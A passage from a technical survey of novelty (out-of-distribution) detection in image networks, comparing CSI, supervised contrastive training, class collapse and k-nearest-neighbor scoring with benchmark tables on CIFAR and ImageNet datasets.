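The proof treats each embedding as a point that can move freely, whereas a real network produces all of them with the same weights. Weight decay, a routine penalty that keeps weights small, shrinks embeddings during training. In one related method without negatives, embeddings shrank even when Draganov and colleagues switched weight decay off. The theorem also doesn't cover images outside the training set, and the authors leave the link between length and novelty as an open mathematical question.

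Trained networks provide more direct evidence. Draganov and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and found that embeddings were slightly shorter for its test images than for its training images, and much shorter for CIFAR-100 images. Training on CIFAR-100 reversed the pattern, so the difference isn't due to one dataset's images producing short embeddings regardless of training. Sun and colleagues also observed longer embeddings for ID images, although their score removes length by normalizing the embeddings.

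For CSI, length is the stronger half of the basic score. Tack and colleagues tested the two halves separately on networks trained with the full loss, summing over shifts but leaving out the turn prediction. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over the classes of each dataset.

| One-class dataset | Similarity only | Length only | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 92.7 | 93.3 |
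| CIFAR-100 | 86.6 | 87.7 | 88.8 |
| ImageNet-30 | 83.2 | 88.6 | 89.3 |

The length of an image's feature vector can be computed without comparing the image to any training image, and it scores higher than nearest-neighbor similarity on all three datasets. Combining the two improves on length alone by about one point at most. CSI's results are therefore good evidence for its training method but only weak evidence for nearest-neighbor scoring.

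### Results with and without labels

With the full score, CSI reached an average AUROC of 94.3% on one-class CIFAR-10, 89.6% on CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broad classes, and 91.6% on ImageNet-30. The best earlier results Tack and colleagues list are 90.1%, 79.8% and 85.7%, all from networks that predict how an image has been transformed.

Some pairs of classes were harder to tell apart than the averages suggest. A network trained on cats gave an AUROC of only 67.0% when the novel images were dogs, and one trained on deer gave 69.0% for horses. Swapping the training and novel classes can also change the result. After training on cars, CSI detected trucks with an AUROC of 95.0%, but after training on trucks, its AUROC for cars was only 72.3%.

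The benefit is less clear when the training set contains many classes. After training on CIFAR-10 without labels, CSI reached 99.8% on SVHN and 89.2% on CIFAR-100. SSD reached 99.6% and 90.6% without shifted negatives, though with a larger network. Tack and colleagues tested the separate components only in the one-class setting, so it is unknown how much the shifts contribute to the unlabeled multi-class results.

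When class labels are available, CSI combines each image's class and rotation into a joint label, so CIFAR-10 has 40 labels instead of ten. The training loss is a supervised contrastive loss, in which all images with the same joint label are positives. For an upright dog, other upright dogs are positives, while sideways dogs and upright cats are negatives. CSI doesn't need L_shift here because the joint labels already include the rotation.

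This version scores an image by the maximum softmax probability of a linear classifier trained on the embeddings, rather than by distance. A slower variant classifies the image in all four orientations and averages the logits before applying the softmax. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 85.8% with an ordinary classifier, 88.6% with the supervised contrastive loss, 90.5% with the joint labels and 92.2% with the four orientations averaged. Classification accuracy also rose, from 93.0% to 96.1%.

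In the unlabeled case, a linear classifier trained on the embeddings reached 90.5% accuracy with SimCLR and 90.2% with CSI. Rotated negatives can evidently make features better for detecting novelty without making them better for telling classes apart.

### Weaker results in other hands

Two other groups have tested CSI on labeled data, with mixed results. The table compares CSI with the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier using the same type of network. Each AUROC figure is an average over several novel datasets, and the two groups used different datasets.

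| Test | CSI, AUROC | Softmax, AUROC | CSI, accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 89.5 | 88.0 | 91.2 | 95.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 92.0 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 95.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 66.3 | 77.8 | 61.6 | 77.3 |
| Sun and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.9 | 90.9 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
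| Sun and colleagues, DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 78.4 | 92.1 | 93.5 | 94.4 |
| Sun and colleagues, DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 75.4 | 68.5 | 75.1 |

CSI beats the baseline in all three CIFAR-10 tests with a ResNet-18, the network Tack and colleagues used. It does much worse than the baseline on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

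Poor training probably contributed to the CIFAR-100 failures. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, CSI was almost 16 points less accurate than an ordinary classifier, whereas Tack and colleagues found that CSI improved accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tack and colleagues trained the labeled version for 700 passes through the data. Zhang and colleagues used 100 passes by default, but they adopted each method's official settings where possible, so they may have trained CSI for more.

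CIFAR-100 could also be harder for the method itself. A batch of 128 photographs contains one or two from each of the 100 classes. With joint labels, a view then has between three and four positives on average, compared with about 26 on CIFAR-10, so the labels influence the embeddings much less. Tack and colleagues did not test CSI on all of CIFAR-100 at once, so the retests do not contradict any original result.

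Poor training is a less convincing explanation for the DenseNet result on CIFAR-10, because accuracy there is only 0.9 points below the ordinary classifier's. Sun and colleagues also used the same novel datasets as in their successful ResNet test, so some part of the score seems to have worked less well on the new network. That part may be the length of the representation, if the score included it, because length depends on weight decay and other training settings that have little to do with accuracy. This is a guess, since neither group varied the network, the training and the score one at a time. At the least, CSI seems to need careful tuning for each new network and dataset.

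Tuning CSI on a large dataset would take a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues estimated that training it on ImageNet-1K would take three months on eight Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics cards, and left it out of their ImageNet comparison. Zhang and colleagues also left it out because they lacked the computing power. Newer hardware would shorten training, but much of the computation is inherent to the method, which processes every photograph in four orientations and, in the unlabeled version, makes 1,000 passes through the data. The largest training set Tack and colleagues used was CIFAR-10, which has about 4% as many images as ImageNet-1K.

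## Contrastive training with class labels

CSI's labeled version uses the supervised contrastive loss, or SupCon. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak et al., 2020) proposed it as a replacement for cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. SimCLR trains without labels, so it pushes apart the representations of two photographs of different dogs, while SupCon uses the labels to pull them together.

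### The loss on a small batch

SupCon keeps SimCLR's two views per image and its softmax over similarities. Let p(i, j) be the softmax probability that view i gives to view j, and let P be the set of all other views with the same label as view i. The loss for view i is

L_out = −(1/|P|) Σ log p(i, j),

where the sum runs over the views j in P and |P| is their number. If P contains only the view's own partner, this is the SimCLR loss.

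In the earlier SimCLR example, a view had a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 with two other views. Suppose the view shows a dog, the one at 0.5 shows a second dog, and the one at 0.1 shows a cat. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities are 61%, 27% and 12%. The two positives contribute losses of 0.50 and 1.30, and the SupCon loss is their average, 0.90. If the second dog's similarity rises to 0.9, the SupCon loss falls to 0.79. The same change would raise the SimCLR loss from 0.50 to 0.79.

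Cross-entropy computes the loss for each image separately. The classifier's last layer holds one weight vector per class, and training moves each embedding toward the vector for its class. If a dog image gets a logit of 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", its loss is 0.13 regardless of where other dog images are embedded. Dog images still tend to end up close together, but only because training moves them toward the same weight vector.

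Khosla and colleagues train the encoder with SupCon, discard the projection head, and then train a linear classifier on the encoder's embeddings. With a ResNet-50, this gave 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.0% and 75.3% for cross-entropy.

### Averaging outside or inside the logarithm

There is another natural way to extend SimCLR to several positives, which is to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm:

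L_in = −log[(1/|P|) Σ p(i, j)].

In the example this gives 0.82 instead of 0.90. The values are close, but the two losses train the network differently. Khosla and colleagues derive a gradient that pulls view i toward a positive j with strength (x − p(i, j))/τ. For the outside form, x is 1/|P|. For the inside form, x is p(i, j) divided by the total probability of all the positives. A negative strength pushes view i away from j. The forces for the first dog are as follows.

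| Other view | Average outside the log | Average inside the log |
|---|---|---|
| Partner, similarity 0.9 | push of 0.21 | pull of 0.17 |
| Second dog, similarity 0.5 | pull of 0.46 | pull of 0.08 |
| Cat, similarity 0.1 | push of 0.24 | push of 0.24 |

The outside form is lowest when the two positives have equal probabilities, so it pulls hardest on the one that is still far away. The inside form depends only on the sum of their probabilities, which is easiest to raise by pulling the closer positive even closer. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out that the inside form is satisfied once a single positive is closer than all the negatives.

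On ImageNet, Khosla and colleagues got 78.7% accuracy with the outside form and 67.4% with the inside form, so they adopted the outside form as SupCon. They explain that dividing by |P| inside the logarithm only adds a constant to the loss, which doesn't affect training.

Yet Sehwag and colleagues' printed formula for SSD+, the labeled version of SSD, has the average inside the logarithm, and Tack and colleagues' formula has a sum over the positives there. Either group may have trained with the outside form, since printed formulas don't always match the code. It is also unclear how much the choice matters for novelty detection, because Khosla and colleagues compared the forms on classification. The inside form pulls only weakly on distant members of a class, which could even be an advantage if squeezing classes together is harmful.

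### Where the loss sends each class

Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out which arrangement of the training images minimizes the outside form of the loss. Each class shrinks to a single point, and the class points form a regular simplex, meaning that they are equally far apart and balanced around the center of the sphere. Two classes sit at opposite ends, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. With K classes, the cosine similarity between any two class points is −1/(K − 1), so the angle between them is about 96 degrees for ten classes and just over 90 degrees for a hundred.

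The best arrangement for one batch depends on which labels are in it, so to prove the result, Graf and colleagues had to add up the attraction and repulsion over every possible batch. They assume that the classes are the same size, that the embedding has at least K − 1 dimensions, and that the encoder can put each training image anywhere on the sphere. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) also makes the last assumption and calls such an encoder "infinitely powerful".

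Cross-entropy leads to the same arrangement if the length of the embeddings and the size of the weights are limited. The two losses therefore differ mainly in how close training gets to that arrangement. When Graf and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SupCon packed the embeddings of the training images more tightly around their class averages than cross-entropy did, and spread those averages more evenly.

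It didn't reach the ideal on CIFAR-10, probably because of the network's design. A standard ResNet replaces negative outputs with zero at the end of each block, so no two embeddings can be more than 90 degrees apart, but the ideal for ten classes requires 96 degrees. Graf and colleagues also applied the loss directly to the encoder's output. Most detectors put a projection head between the encoder and the loss, so their encoders' embeddings may keep more variation than the theorem implies.

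### Tight clusters and empty space

This geometry may make SupCon useful for novelty detection, because if the known classes occupy a few tiny regions, almost any other location is a sign of novelty. This argument depends on several premises, some less certain than others.

Training has to make the classes compact, and the measurements by Graf and colleagues support the claim that it does so for training images. New images of the same classes also have to land in the same small regions, or the detector will reject them. The theorem doesn't cover new images. High test accuracy is encouraging but not sufficient, because an image can be on the right side of a class boundary and still be far from the rest of its class.

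Most of the sphere is empty. In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given class point is almost always within about 0.1 of zero. Even if each of ten clusters covered everything within 60 degrees of its center, together they would cover a negligible fraction of the sphere.

Finally, novel images have to land in the empty part, and neither SupCon nor SimCLR guarantees this. The network has learned to send a wide variety of furry, four-legged shapes to the same point, so it may well send a wolf there too instead of in a random direction.

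### What a collapsed class may hide

The last premise is least likely to hold when training fully minimizes the loss. At that minimum, the network discards everything that distinguishes one dog from another, which researchers call class collapse. Wolves differ from dogs in traits such as muzzle shape, which also varies among dogs. If the network ignores those traits, it may map a wolf to the same point as the dogs, and then no distance-based score can detect the wolf.

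In the toy example by Winkens and colleagues, where a classifier could ignore the vertical axis, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 67%. Adding a contrastive loss raised it to 100%.

The CIFAR-10 classifier that Kamoi and Kobayashi studied illustrates how collapse could hurt novelty detection on real images. A regular simplex of ten points spans nine dimensions, the number that sufficed for classification in that network. In a fully collapsed network, the training images would not vary in the other 503 directions, which were better for detecting house numbers as novel. Training would have done little to encourage variation in those directions for any image, although a novel image that did vary there would be very easy to detect.

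Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, show that collapse is a matter of degree. They combine two losses,

L = (1 − α) L_sup + α L_self,

where L_sup pulls together different images of a class and L_self pulls together only the views of one image. They prove that the best arrangement always belongs to a family controlled by a single number δ between 0 and 1. When the classes are large, their formulas reduce to a similarity of about 1 − δ² between two images of the same class and about −(1 − δ²)/(K − 1) between images of different classes. At δ = 0 every class is a point. At δ = 1 all images are equally far apart and the classes have disappeared. With ten classes and δ = 0.5, two dogs have a similarity of 0.75, while a dog and a cat have a similarity of −0.08.

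The proof requires nearly as many dimensions as there are training images, or about 50,000 for CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues found that the predictions still held in experiments with fewer dimensions, and that settings between the two extremes improved transfer to new classification tasks. This result is only indirectly relevant to novelty detection, which, like transfer, benefits from features that the original labels didn't require.

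The transfer results of Khosla and colleagues are less worrying. They fine-tuned ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s on each of 12 other datasets. The average score was 84.3% after pretraining with SupCon, 84.7% with cross-entropy and 84.8% with SimCLR. However, fine-tuning can restore features that the network discarded during pretraining. A novelty detector normally uses the encoder without further training, so the loss of those features could harm it more.

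### A classifier with a contrastive loss added

Winkens and colleagues tested a similar combination on novelty detection five years before Lee and colleagues published their theory. They attached two heads to one encoder and trained one with cross-entropy and the other with the SimCLR loss. They used the SimCLR loss alone for 1,000 passes through the data, then both losses for another 100 passes on CIFAR-10 or 200 on CIFAR-100, giving the classification loss 100 times the weight of the SimCLR loss.

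They also used label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 100%. Increasing the logits indefinitely then no longer keeps lowering the loss, and the clusters tend to be tighter. The detector fits a separate Gaussian to each class and scores an image by its highest density under any of these Gaussians.

The experiment turned the two ingredients on and off separately. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over five runs.

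| Training | CIFAR-100 vs. CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 63.9 | 81.1 | 96.7 |
| With label smoothing | 74.1 | 90.8 | 99.2 |
| With contrastive loss | 72.1 | 90.9 | 98.8 |
| With both | 78.3 | 92.9 | 99.5 |

In each pair, the first dataset is the training data and the second is the novel data. Label smoothing takes almost no extra computation and helps about as much as the contrastive loss. On top of label smoothing, the contrastive loss adds 4.2, 2.1 and 0.3 points. Tighter clusters and richer features therefore each seem to add something the other doesn't, at least with a Gaussian score.

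Winkens and colleagues suspect that an ordinary classifier learns the features needed for near-OOD detection only by accident. To test this, they ranked each novel image against the ordinary test images and measured how much its percentile varied between runs. For CIFAR-100 images and a network trained on CIFAR-10, the contrastive loss reduced the standard deviation from 20.7 to 12.5 percentile points. This fits their explanation, but label smoothing alone reduced it to 12.8, and label smoothing doesn't require the network to learn any additional features.

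Contrastive training largely stopped the network from confusing trees with frogs, but the network still confused pickup trucks with the vehicles it was trained on. Of the 12 novel images that the ordinary classifier scored as least novel, ten were matched to the frog class, including a forest, a willow tree and a lobster. The network with contrastive training ranked most of these as much more novel. Its 12 worst mistakes included seven pickup trucks, two buses and a streetcar, nearly all of which it matched to the automobile or truck class.

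Winkens and colleagues raised the weight of the classification loss from 1 to 1,000, which should eventually have hurt novelty detection if a strong pull toward the classes destroyed useful information. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose slightly, from 91.9% to 92.9%. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and photographs of places as the novel data, it fell from 87.3% to 85.9%. These results show little sign of harmful collapse, although the SimCLR loss was active throughout and may have prevented it.

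They also tested higher temperatures than Sehwag and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 92.9% at both 0.5 and 1, and 91.9% at 2, so raising the temperature above 0.5 seems to have little benefit.

### Putting the labels into the contrastive loss

SSD+ trains with the supervised contrastive loss alone, so it needs no weight to balance two losses. Sehwag and colleagues then score images as in SSD, with one Gaussian for the whole training set. They found that also using the class labels in the score worked less well, so the labels affect only the training.

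Sehwag and colleagues report an average AUROC of 92.4% over four pairs of datasets, compared with 91.6% for Winkens and colleagues. However, Winkens and colleagues used a ResNet-50 three times as wide as the standard one that Sehwag and colleagues used. Winkens and colleagues also published results at standard width, which allow a fairer comparison.

| Training data | Novel data | SSD+ | Winkens, triple width | Winkens, standard width |
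|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 93.4 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.9 | 99.5 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 98.2 | 95.6 | 96.5 |
| Average | | 92.4 | 91.6 | 89.6 |

At equal width, SSD+'s lead grows from 0.8 points to almost three. But its 78.3% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 appears to come from a different score. Sehwag and colleagues write that the Gaussian score reached 72.1% on this pair, and that they got 78.3% from the softmax probabilities of a small classifier trained on the embeddings. Using 72.1% instead lowers the SSD+ average to 90.9%, which is below the average of Winkens and colleagues' wide network but above that of their standard one.

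The same pair provides some evidence against the strongest version of the collapse objection. If SupCon had erased the variation that the Gaussian score depends on, SSD+ should have scored below SSD, as the cross-entropy network did, but SSD+ scored 2.5 points higher than SSD.

On this pair, the advantage over cross-entropy is almost 17 points with the Gaussian score but only 0.3 with softmax probabilities. The larger gain may therefore come from embeddings that a Gaussian fits better, rather than from embeddings that contain much more information about novelty.

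### Both losses under the softmax score

Tack and colleagues compared the losses more directly by training a ResNet-18 with each and scoring both models by maximum softmax probability. For SupCon, they tried temperatures of 0.07 and 0.5 and kept 0.5, which worked better. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over five runs, while the ImageNet-30 figures come from one run.

| Training data | Novel data | Cross-entropy, AUROC | SupCon, AUROC |
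|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 88.6 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.8 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended CIFAR-10 images | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| ImageNet-30 | Birds (CUB-200) | 88.0 | 86.3 |
| ImageNet-30 | Dogs | 96.7 | 95.6 |
| ImageNet-30 | Pets | 95.0 | 94.2 |
| ImageNet-30 | Places | 90.5 | 89.7 |
| ImageNet-30 | Objects (Caltech-256) | 90.6 | 90.2 |
| ImageNet-30 | Flowers | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| ImageNet-30 | Food | 79.8 | 81.2 |
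| ImageNet-30 | Textures | 90.1 | 92.1 |

With CIFAR-10 as the known data, SupCon is much better at detecting house numbers and moderately better at detecting CIFAR-100. It gains almost nothing on the blends of CIFAR-10 images. If tight clusters left useful gaps between the classes, the blends might be expected to fall into them. But the softmax score doesn't measure distance to the clusters, so it could miss a blend that is far from all of them.

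On ImageNet-30, SupCon does worse than cross-entropy on five of the eight test sets, and the averages are nearly equal (90.2% for SupCon and 90.1% for cross-entropy). SupCon raised classification accuracy from 94.3% to 96.9% but did not improve detection overall. With only one run, differences of about a point may be due to chance, but an advantage as large as the one on house numbers would probably have been visible.

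## Scoring by distance to the k-th nearest neighbor

The k-NN score of Sun and colleagues is the distance from a new image's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbor among the training embeddings. A large score indicates novelty. Unlike a softmax score, it measures how far the image is from the training data. Computing it requires no class labels and no fitted mean or covariance matrix.

### The algorithm

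Setting up the detector takes four steps:

1. Pass every training image through the trained encoder and take its penultimate embedding.
2. Divide each embedding by its length and store the result. For CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, that means 50,000 embeddings of 512 numbers, or about 100 megabytes.
3. Choose the number of neighbors, k.
4. Score some ID images and set the threshold so that it accepts a chosen share of them, typically 95%.

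To test a new image, the detector computes its normalized embedding, measures the distance to every stored embedding and sorts the distances. It rejects the image if the k-th smallest distance is above the threshold.

Suppose an encoder outputs only two numbers, so the normalized embeddings lie on a circle. Three training images are at 0, 5 and 10 degrees, and three more are at 90, 95 and 100 degrees. With k = 2, two test images get these scores.

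| Test image | Nearest neighbor | Second nearest | k-NN score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 7° | 5° (2° away) | 10° (3° away) | 0.05 |
| At 50° | 10° (40° away) | 90° (40° away) | 0.68 |

The threshold can be set from the training images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes each training image's distance to its own k-th neighbor and, for an error rate of 5%, uses the 95th percentile of these distances as the threshold. In the example, the second-neighbor distances are 0.09 for the images at 5 and 95 degrees and 0.17 for the other four. A threshold of 0.2 therefore accepts all six, along with the test image at 7 degrees, and rejects the one at 50 degrees. If the encoder packs its training images more tightly than new images of the same classes, a threshold set from the training images would be too strict, and held-out ID images are a safer choice.

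The average direction of the six training images is exactly 50 degrees, so a detector that compared new images with that average would rate the novel image as perfectly typical. SSD's Gaussian score would detect the novel image, because the training images vary very little along the line from the center of the circle toward 50 degrees, and the novel image lies almost six standard deviations from their mean along that line. Since both scores work in this simple case, the example shows how the neighbor score works but not that it is better than the Gaussian score.

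The squared distance between two vectors is ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b, which equals 2 − 2 cos θ when both have length one. At 40 degrees the cosine is 0.766, so the distance is √0.468 ≈ 0.68, as in the table. With k = 1, the k-NN score therefore ranks images in the same order as the cosine term in CSI would on the same embeddings.

### Why normalization matters

Without normalization, an embedding's length can affect the distance more than its direction does. For example, a training embedding of length 10 can be nearer to an OOD embedding that points in a different direction than to a longer ID embedding that points in a similar direction.

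| Test embedding | Length | Angle to training embedding | Raw distance | Normalized distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 10 | 60° | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| OOD | 2 | 80° | 9.85 | 1.29 |

Raw distance ranks the OOD embedding as more familiar, and normalizing corrects the order. A short vector lies near the origin whatever its direction, so it is only about 10 away from every training embedding of length 10. Two long embeddings, by contrast, can be far apart even if the angle between them is modest.

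In Sun and colleagues' tests of a network trained with SupCon on ImageNet, normalizing the embeddings lowered the average FPR95 by 61.05 points, to 38.5%. Without normalization, the detector must have accepted about 99.5% of the OOD images at this threshold, compared with 95% for random guessing. The raw distance did worse than chance because it made OOD images look more familiar than many ID images.

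Other scores based on embeddings also benefit from normalization. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) trains a network to estimate how common each embedding is, and finds that normalizing the embeddings first greatly improves the detection of far-OOD images. Its example is a perfect image of a cat that a detector might reject only because its embedding is unusually long. Normalization can also help Gaussian scores, which matters when comparing them with neighbor distances.

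### Length as a nuisance and as a signal

The ablation is consistent with CSI, in which length was a better sign of novelty than similarity to the nearest neighbor, because both results follow from ID embeddings tending to be longer. Tack and colleagues multiply similarity by length, so a long embedding counts as more familiar. In the example above, the ID embedding would score 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the OOD embedding 0.17 × 2 ≈ 0.35. Raw Euclidean distance makes a long embedding look more novel, since it tends to be far from everything. Normalizing removes length from the score, which prevents this error but also discards useful evidence of familiarity.

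Discarding length may lose little information, because length and neighbor distance partly measure the same thing. Draganov and colleagues linked length to crowding in a simulation, where they measured crowding by the cosine distance to the tenth nearest neighbor. This distance ranks embeddings exactly as the k-NN score does with k = 10. Embeddings with very good k-NN scores were always fairly long. The normalizing flow's estimates also correlated with embedding length, even when the flow was given only normalized embeddings.

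Length is also less dependable than direction. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied a wide range of pretrained classifiers and found that OOD embeddings are not generally shorter than in-distribution ones. In some networks, the typical length also varied greatly between classes, so a score that rose with length would favor some familiar classes over others.

An image can also have a short embedding because it is ambiguous. Draganov and colleagues used a dataset in which about 50 people had labeled each CIFAR-10 test image, and found that people agreed more about images with longer embeddings. A length-based score would presumably rate a confusing photograph of a cat as more novel than a clear one, even though both are ID. Whether to keep length thus depends on the network, and Sun and colleagues don't report a version of their score that multiplies length back in.

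### Training and scoring on CIFAR-10

Sun and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with cross-entropy and one with SupCon, then scored each network's embeddings with both k-NN and a Gaussian. The table gives FPR95, here the share of OOD images accepted, averaged over five OOD datasets.

| Training loss | Gaussian score, FPR95 | k-NN score, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 37.94% | 29.15% |
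| SupCon | 16.52% | 11.07% |

Switching from the Gaussian to the k-NN score lowers FPR95 by 8.8 points on the cross-entropy network and by 5.5 points on the SupCon network. Switching from cross-entropy to SupCon lowers it by 21.4 points with the Gaussian score and by 18.1 points with the k-NN score. The change in training therefore accounts for most of the improvement from the worst combination to the best.

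However, the SupCon network also trained for longer, making 500 passes through the data while the cross-entropy network made 100. The longer training may account for some of the 18-to-21-point gap, but the experiment can't show how much. Sehwag and colleagues trained their cross-entropy network for 500 passes and found a smaller gap. With SVHN as the novel data, their Gaussian AUROC was 99.6% for cross-entropy and 99.9% for SupCon, compared with 97.8% and 99.7% here. But they also used a larger network and chose the best of several Gaussian settings for the cross-entropy result, so the smaller gap is only weak evidence that longer training matters.

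The comparison between scores is cleaner because both use the same trained network, but it is unclear how the Gaussian score was set up. Sun and colleagues describe SSD+ as fitting a separate Gaussian to each class, but Sehwag and colleagues had found that a single Gaussian for the whole training set worked better. If the experiment used one per class, it may understate how well the Gaussian score can perform.

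The averages also hide large differences between the OOD datasets. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 are collections of scenes.

| OOD data, FPR95 | Cross-entropy, Gaussian | Cross-entropy, k-NN | SupCon, Gaussian | SupCon, k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 9.2 | 28.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| LSUN | 67.7 | 18.5 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| iSUN | 6.0 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 20.1 |
| Textures | 23.2 | 26.7 | 13.0 | 8.1 |
| Places365 | 83.5 | 47.8 | 28.4 | 23.0 |

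On the cross-entropy network, the Gaussian score beats the k-NN score on three of the five datasets, but the k-NN score has the better average because the Gaussian score does extremely badly on LSUN and Places365. On the SupCon network, the k-NN score is ahead on every dataset except SVHN, where both are nearly perfect. So the evidence for k-NN is more consistent on contrastive embeddings, though its average lead is smaller there.

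SupCon doesn't always help either. With the Gaussian score, it raises FPR95 on iSUN from 6.0% to 33.6%.

The k-NN score also outperformed the Gaussian score on harder tests. When CIFAR-100 was the novel data, the SupCon network accepted 45.5% of the OOD images with the Gaussian score and 38.8% with k-NN, which is still more than three times the average on the easier datasets. On a DenseNet-101 trained with SupCon, the k-NN score lowered FPR95 from 16.2% to 12.2% for CIFAR-10 and from 43.4% to 37.3% for CIFAR-100. The corresponding AUROC gains were under one point, so most of the benefit is at the strict threshold.

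### Results from other groups and losses

A later test supports the result for k-NN without contrastive training. *OODD* (2025) applies the score to ResNet-18s from the OpenOOD benchmark, which were trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. The k-NN score modestly outperformed the older maximum softmax probability baseline, with an AUROC of 93.0% versus 90.7% on far-OOD images and 90.6% versus 88.0% on near-OOD images.

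Whether k-NN beats a Gaussian can depend on how the network was trained. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022) introduces CIDER, a contrastive training method that explicitly pushes the classes apart. The paper compares both scores on ResNet-34s trained on CIFAR-100, again averaging over five OOD datasets.

| Training loss | Gaussian score, FPR95 | k-NN score, FPR95 |
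|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 67.2% | 60.2% |
| CIDER | 44.4% | 46.9% |

With SupCon, k-NN's average FPR95 is 6.9 points lower than the Gaussian score's, but most of that difference comes from a single OOD dataset, where k-NN lowers FPR95 from 79.4% to 49.0%. On two of the other datasets, k-NN does worse than the Gaussian score. With CIDER, the Gaussian score is better by 2.5 points on average. Training with CIDER instead of SupCon lowers average FPR95 by 13 to 23 points, a much larger effect than changing the score.

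The two CIFAR-100 experiments with SupCon and k-NN also gave very different results, with an FPR95 of 37.3% on the DenseNet and 60.2% on the ResNet-34. The network and training details can evidently matter more than the choice between these scores.

### How many neighbors

With k = 1, one odd training image can make a whole region look familiar. If a mislabeled or unusual training image sits at 50 degrees in the circle example, the novel test image at 50 degrees has a nearest-neighbor distance of zero, and the detector accepts it. With k = 2, the test image still scores 0.68, because its second-nearest neighbor is 40 degrees away.

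Setting k too large causes a different problem. Without the odd image, each cluster on the circle has three members, so with k = 4 the fourth neighbor has to come from the other cluster. The familiar image at 7 degrees then scores 1.33 and the novel image at 50 degrees, halfway between the clusters, scores 0.77, so the method ranks the familiar image as more novel.

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k from 1 to 5,000 and used a validation method from earlier work to choose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. These are about 1%, 40% and 80% of the images in an average class, so there is no obvious rule for setting k from the class size. When k is close to the size of a class, the score probably behaves more like a distance to the whole class than to a few similar images.

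The best k also varies in other kinds of data. Bukhsh and Saeed (2022) applied the method to sound recordings in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, using k = 5 for a dataset of spoken words and k = 100 for one of vocal sounds such as coughs and sneezes. The threshold can be set with only ID data, but k must also be chosen, and it can't be tuned on the unforeseen inputs the method is meant to detect.

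### The k-th distance or the average

Some detectors average the distances to all k neighbors instead of using only the k-th. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, treat both as cases of one formula. If d₁ to d_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbors, the score is

D = [(d₁^q + … + d_k^q)/k]^(1/q).

Setting q = 1 makes D the average distance. Setting q = 2 ranks images by their average squared distance, the score that Bergman and colleagues used. As q grows, the largest distance counts for more, and in the limit D is the k-th distance.

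On the ImageNet network, Sun and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally with the best k for each. They prefer the k-th distance because it fits their theoretical argument more directly.

Gu and colleagues found that, on data that did not come from neural networks, averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbors worked slightly better than using only the k-th distance. Averaging had the higher AUROC on all six datasets, most with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. The average also gives weight to the closest neighbors, so it acts somewhat like a smaller k. Comparing the two methods at the same k may therefore partly reflect which k suits the data.

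### Which embedding to use

The distance can be computed from the output of the encoder's penultimate layer or of the projection head. On the ImageNet network, Sun and colleagues got better results from the penultimate layer on all four OOD datasets. They suggest that this layer retains more information because its output has 2,048 dimensions, while the head's has 128. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the head discards information such as an image's rotation.

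The layers differ in more than their number of dimensions. The contrastive loss acts directly on the head's output, so any collapse of the classes should be strongest there. The experiment doesn't show which difference makes the head worse.

Capping unusually large values in the embedding before measuring distances can also improve detection. Novel images sometimes activate a few features far more strongly than ID images do, and these values can dominate the embedding's direction. On the ImageNet network, capping lowered FPR95 from 38.5% to 26.5%. By comparison, replacing the Gaussian score with k-NN on the CIFAR-10 network gained only 5.5 points.

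### Older detectors on the same embeddings

Many other outlier detectors also avoid assuming a bell curve. Sun and colleagues ran five on the embeddings of their CIFAR-10 SupCon network:

- **Local outlier factor (LOF)** compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbors' surroundings are.
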